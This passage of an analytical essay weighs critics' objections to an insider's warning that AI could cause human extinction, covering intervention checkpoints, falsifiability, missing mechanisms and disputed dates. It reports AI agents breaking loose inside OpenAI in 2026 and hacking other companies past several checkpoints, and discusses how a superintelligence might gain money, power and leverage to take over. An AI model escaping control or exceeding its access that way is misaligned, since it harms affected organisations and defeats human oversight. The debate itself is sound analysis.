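Coxon's argument is hard to criticize for being too long, because he left most of it out. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a fuller version. It is a form of the standard case and rests on four claims. An opponent can dispute any of these claims, but the number of claims is not in itself an objection.

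Swoboda and colleagues examine a better version of the complaint, which they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. People would have many opportunities to notice a problem and step in before AI ended humanity, and a catastrophe requires all of those opportunities to fail. To prevent one, people would have to notice the problem in time and be both able and willing to stop it, and each side can look for evidence about those conditions.

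The summer of 2026 provided a partial test. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since their book came out, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recount that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and the public learned in August that things had been much worse. Sceptics can say that people did find out and nobody died, but the agents had got past several checkpoints first and were much weaker than the systems that worry Coxon.

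He would presumably reply to the checkpoint argument that companies in a race will be reluctant to stop, even when they see a warning, if they expect a rival to overtake them. This is plausible, and the best point in his thread, but he supported it with his impression of his colleagues and gave no example of a company ignoring a warning.

### Past false alarms

Ball finds it strange that people panicked over claims that Nick Bostrom and Stephen Hawking had made years earlier. *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people* gives a more damaging precedent. In 2023 the author heard of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. This precedent is much closer than a failed famine forecast, because the same kind of person made the same kind of prediction about one of the same companies.

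The engineer was wrong about the date, which should make people more suspicious of any insider who thinks the crucial moment is close. The mistake is weaker evidence about what would happen if runaway self-improvement did begin. The story is also a single recollection, and nobody in this dispute has systematically collected and checked insiders' predictions.

Most of the earlier warnings have not failed, either. Lichtenberg counts at least four since 2023, including Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and a letter in July 2026 from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies. Hinton put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%, and a few years without one don't refute that estimate. Leike's complaint that OpenAI had neglected safety was about the present. Ball is right that people had heard such warnings before, but a repeated warning is a false alarm only if what it predicted hasn't happened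 by the date it gave.

### Claims that nothing could refute

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen called the fear of AI unscientific. He asked what hypothesis worried people were testing, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that the danger was getting close. He also suggested that some of them wanted to profit from regulation, and he compared the movement to a cult. Neither point affects whether the hypothesis is testable.

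*Why They Disagree* (2025), by Truong, Puranam and Koçak, breaks arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. The sceptical case it reconstructs includes Andreessen's charge. It finds that the two sides disagree less about values than about how complex systems behave. Sceptics tend to think that engineers get roughly what they design, while worried people expect behaviour that nobody designed to emerge. Researchers can test these expectations on existing systems, so at least one important premise of the worried side could be refuted.

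The charge does hit Coxon's most famous sentence. If everyone is still alive in 2031, he will not have been wrong, because he wrote only that developers believe AI "could" kill us. Hubinger's number is an improvement, but not a large one. Suppose someone finds two theories equally believable. In one, AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction within ten years, and in the other it has no chance. If humanity survives the ten years, the probability of the first theory becomes:

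0.9 / (0.9 + 1) = 47%

Ten years of survival would lower the probability of his theory only from 50% to 47%, so it would be hardly any evidence against him. The much more extreme claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's book is easier to test this way. If a theory gave a 99% chance of extinction once somebody built a superintelligence, and somebody built one and nothing happened, the theory's probability would fall from 50% to 1%. But this test can't begin until a superintelligence exists, which is when people would least want to run it.

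A 10% estimate can therefore be sensible and still be almost impossible to refute by waiting. Anyone who gives one ought to name earlier signs that would change it, as the participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration did. Coxon and Hubinger didn't do this in their posts. Most of their critics didn't either, though Hamiel comes close when he objects that there is no evidence today of rapid, recursive self-improvement, a claim readers can check as new evidence appears. Hubinger said in the same exchange that self-improvement was happening faster than Anthropic had expected, so he and Hamiel disagree about something measurable. Faster research at one company would still fall well short of the runaway process that Coxon fears.

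### The missing mechanism

Marcus and Hamiel are most convincing when they ask how AI would kill everyone. Marcus grants, for the sake of argument, that machines want to take over, that they are superintelligent and that nobody can unplug them. He says he has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how this would kill every human being, and that Coxon certainly hasn't given one. He thinks the best attempt is in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but he found that part unconvincing. Hamiel advises people always to ask for the scenario, and complains that the usual answer is that a powerful enough AI will "figure it out", which he calls magic.

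People worried about AI catastrophe reply that you can expect to lose to a stronger opponent without knowing how it will beat you. Bensinger and colleagues use the example of the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. A player facing such a system can't name the move that will defeat them, but they would be silly to conclude that they are safe from losing.

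The Go analogy supports the claim that a superintelligence would find moves we haven't thought of. But a game of Go always has a loser, and someone who says that the AI will find a way to kill everyone is assuming that such a way exists. The AI would need electricity, equipment and probably people to work for it, at least at first, and humans live in a great many places.

Critics shouldn't ask for too much detail, either. If Coxon had described a specific plot involving a particular virus and laboratory, that plot would have been very unlikely by the conjunction rule, and Hamiel could have mocked it as science fiction. Critics can reasonably ask for something in between, such as what kind of weapon or leverage the AI would use and which defences would have to fail. Coxon made a start by mentioning hacking and acquiring money and power, but he didn't connect these to extinction.

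On this point the critics have found a real fault in Coxon's case, though it weakens some of his conclusions more than others. Hamiel notes that a survey combined extinction with "disempowerment", and he puts his own probability of disempowerment above zero. A permanent loss of control would still be a catastrophe, and it needs a less demanding mechanism than the death of everyone. Marcus described one route to a smaller disaster in 2023. He told Briefly that people might use AI to cause mayhem, that one country might blame another for it, and that this could lead to nuclear war. He doubted that it would lead to extinction.

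The lack of a known mechanism is also a poor reason to be nearly certain that nothing will happen. Hamiel cites a RAND report that, in his summary, found no evidence that AI could cause extinction. But the sentence he quotes is more modest, saying that the report could not show that AI could "definitely create an extinction threat" and could not rule it out. Hamiel is right that "we can't rule it out" doesn't make a danger likely, and that people who are already frightened tend to read it that way. But the phrase is as compatible with a 20% chance as with one in a billion, so it doesn't support his own claim of "minuscule probabilities".

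Forlini wanted a different kind of detail, such as emails, screenshots, or examples of executives who had ignored warnings. The journalist Ian Krietzberg similarly noted that Coxon had revealed no wrongdoing by a specific company. This is fair criticism of the charge of irresponsibility, and it explains why regulators had nothing to act on. It isn't an objection to Coxon's fear of superintelligence, because such evidence couldn't show what a machine that nobody has built will do.

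Coxon's vagueness is weak evidence of catastrophizing. The worriers in Stöber's experiments typically gave vague answers, but Coxon was writing seven short posts about employers whose secrets he may be obliged to keep, which would make most people vague.

### Dates and certainty

Some of the criticism of Coxon's dates is deserved. His thread said humanity could end within the decade but didn't show how anyone had arrived at that date. He also told the Wall Street Journal that things might be out of control by the end of 2027. As reported, he was describing what "may" happen on the current trajectory in many of the most aggressive scenarios. Those qualifications make the statement easier to defend but much less informative, because the most aggressive scenarios are by definition the ones in which things happen soonest.

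Hubinger's endorsement doesn't quite support the date. He wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036, whereas "the end of the decade" is about 2030. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, the part that falls before the end of 2030 would be:

1 − 0.9^0.43 = 4.4%

(The exponent is 4.3 years out of ten.) Hubinger said more than 10%, and he may not think the risk is spread evenly, so this figure isn't his estimate. But people who combined his number with Coxon's date produced a claim that neither of them made.

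The charge of excessive certainty rests partly on a mistake about what Coxon said. Hamiel says Coxon claimed a "strong chance" that we will all die in the immediate future. Grabien's transcript of one broadcast interview is headlined *In the Immediate Future, There's a Chance We Could All Die*, without the word "strong". Hamiel may have had another interview in mind, but that word turns a remark nearly everyone could accept into one that needs a great deal of evidence. Marcus similarly assures readers that AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030, but Hubinger could agree that it probably won't.

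Coxon was too certain about something else. He wrote that AI systems will soon be able to hack anything and transform any field overnight, not that they might. His whole argument rests on this prediction, which he supported by saying that everyone had seen the progress so far and that it wasn't slowing down. Critics would have had a much stronger case if they had challenged this prediction instead of his temperament.

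Some of his opponents were just as sure. Hamiel calls the claim of extinction "absolutely preposterous", and Marcus tells people they needn't worry about extinction. Marcus at least gives reasons, and his confidence that machines won't try to take over covers only the present and the near future.

### When the worried diagnose the sceptics

People who worry about AI catastrophe also use clinical terms to describe others. Coxon told Axios that there was perhaps "excessive paranoia" about China and about OpenAI among people who use those rivals to justify pressing ahead. According to 尹John, he also said that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in how large the danger is. He may be right about his colleagues, whom he knew. But he gave no more evidence that the fear of China is excessive than Hamiel did for the claim about the psychosis factory.

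In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell answers several sceptical arguments under the heading "Denial". The label takes the danger for granted, but Russell also replies to the arguments. He tells those who say it is too soon to worry that we wouldn't wait to start work if we found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in fifty years. This is a good reply to someone who accepts the danger but wants to postpone dealing with it, though it won't persuade someone who doubts that the danger is real.

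The charge of normalcy bias, the tendency to assume that things will go on as usual, has some experimental support. Yudkowsky made the charge in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), citing an experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley in which smoke seeped into a room where people were filling in forms. Of those who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky concluded that people may stay calm about AI because everyone else looks calm.

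This is a good reason not to treat other people's calm as evidence of safety. Their calm isn't evidence of danger either, because people who ignore smoke look the same from outside as people who correctly see that there isn't any. People also copy alarm. Lichtenberg describes how observers who see enough others endorse a belief may stop weighing their own judgment and follow the others, and this could happen in an AI company whose senior staff all talk about extinction.

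Both people who worry about AI and people who don't can also be accused of motivated reasoning. Marcus, a sceptic, finds it terrifying that people at AI companies justify building something they think could be deadly. He is probably right that they have a motive to believe their own company should be the one to build it. Their salaries might also give them a motive to think AI is safe or, if Hamiel is right about investors, to exaggerate how dangerous it is. When the same motive can explain opposite beliefs, it doesn't help us decide which is false.

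The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, gives an account that isn't aimed at either camp. Torres uses "existential mood" to mean the answers about extinction that a whole society takes for granted, such as whether it is possible and how soon it could come. For most of Western history nearly everyone assumed that humanity could not be destroyed, and after Christianity spread, the reason was largely religious. Those people were calm about extinction without having examined the evidence, as worried people today suspect sceptics are. In the 1850s, physicists worked out that the Earth would one day become uninhabitable, and a sense of inevitable doom entered the culture. The physicists were right, but the people who felt doomed were many millions of years from the danger.
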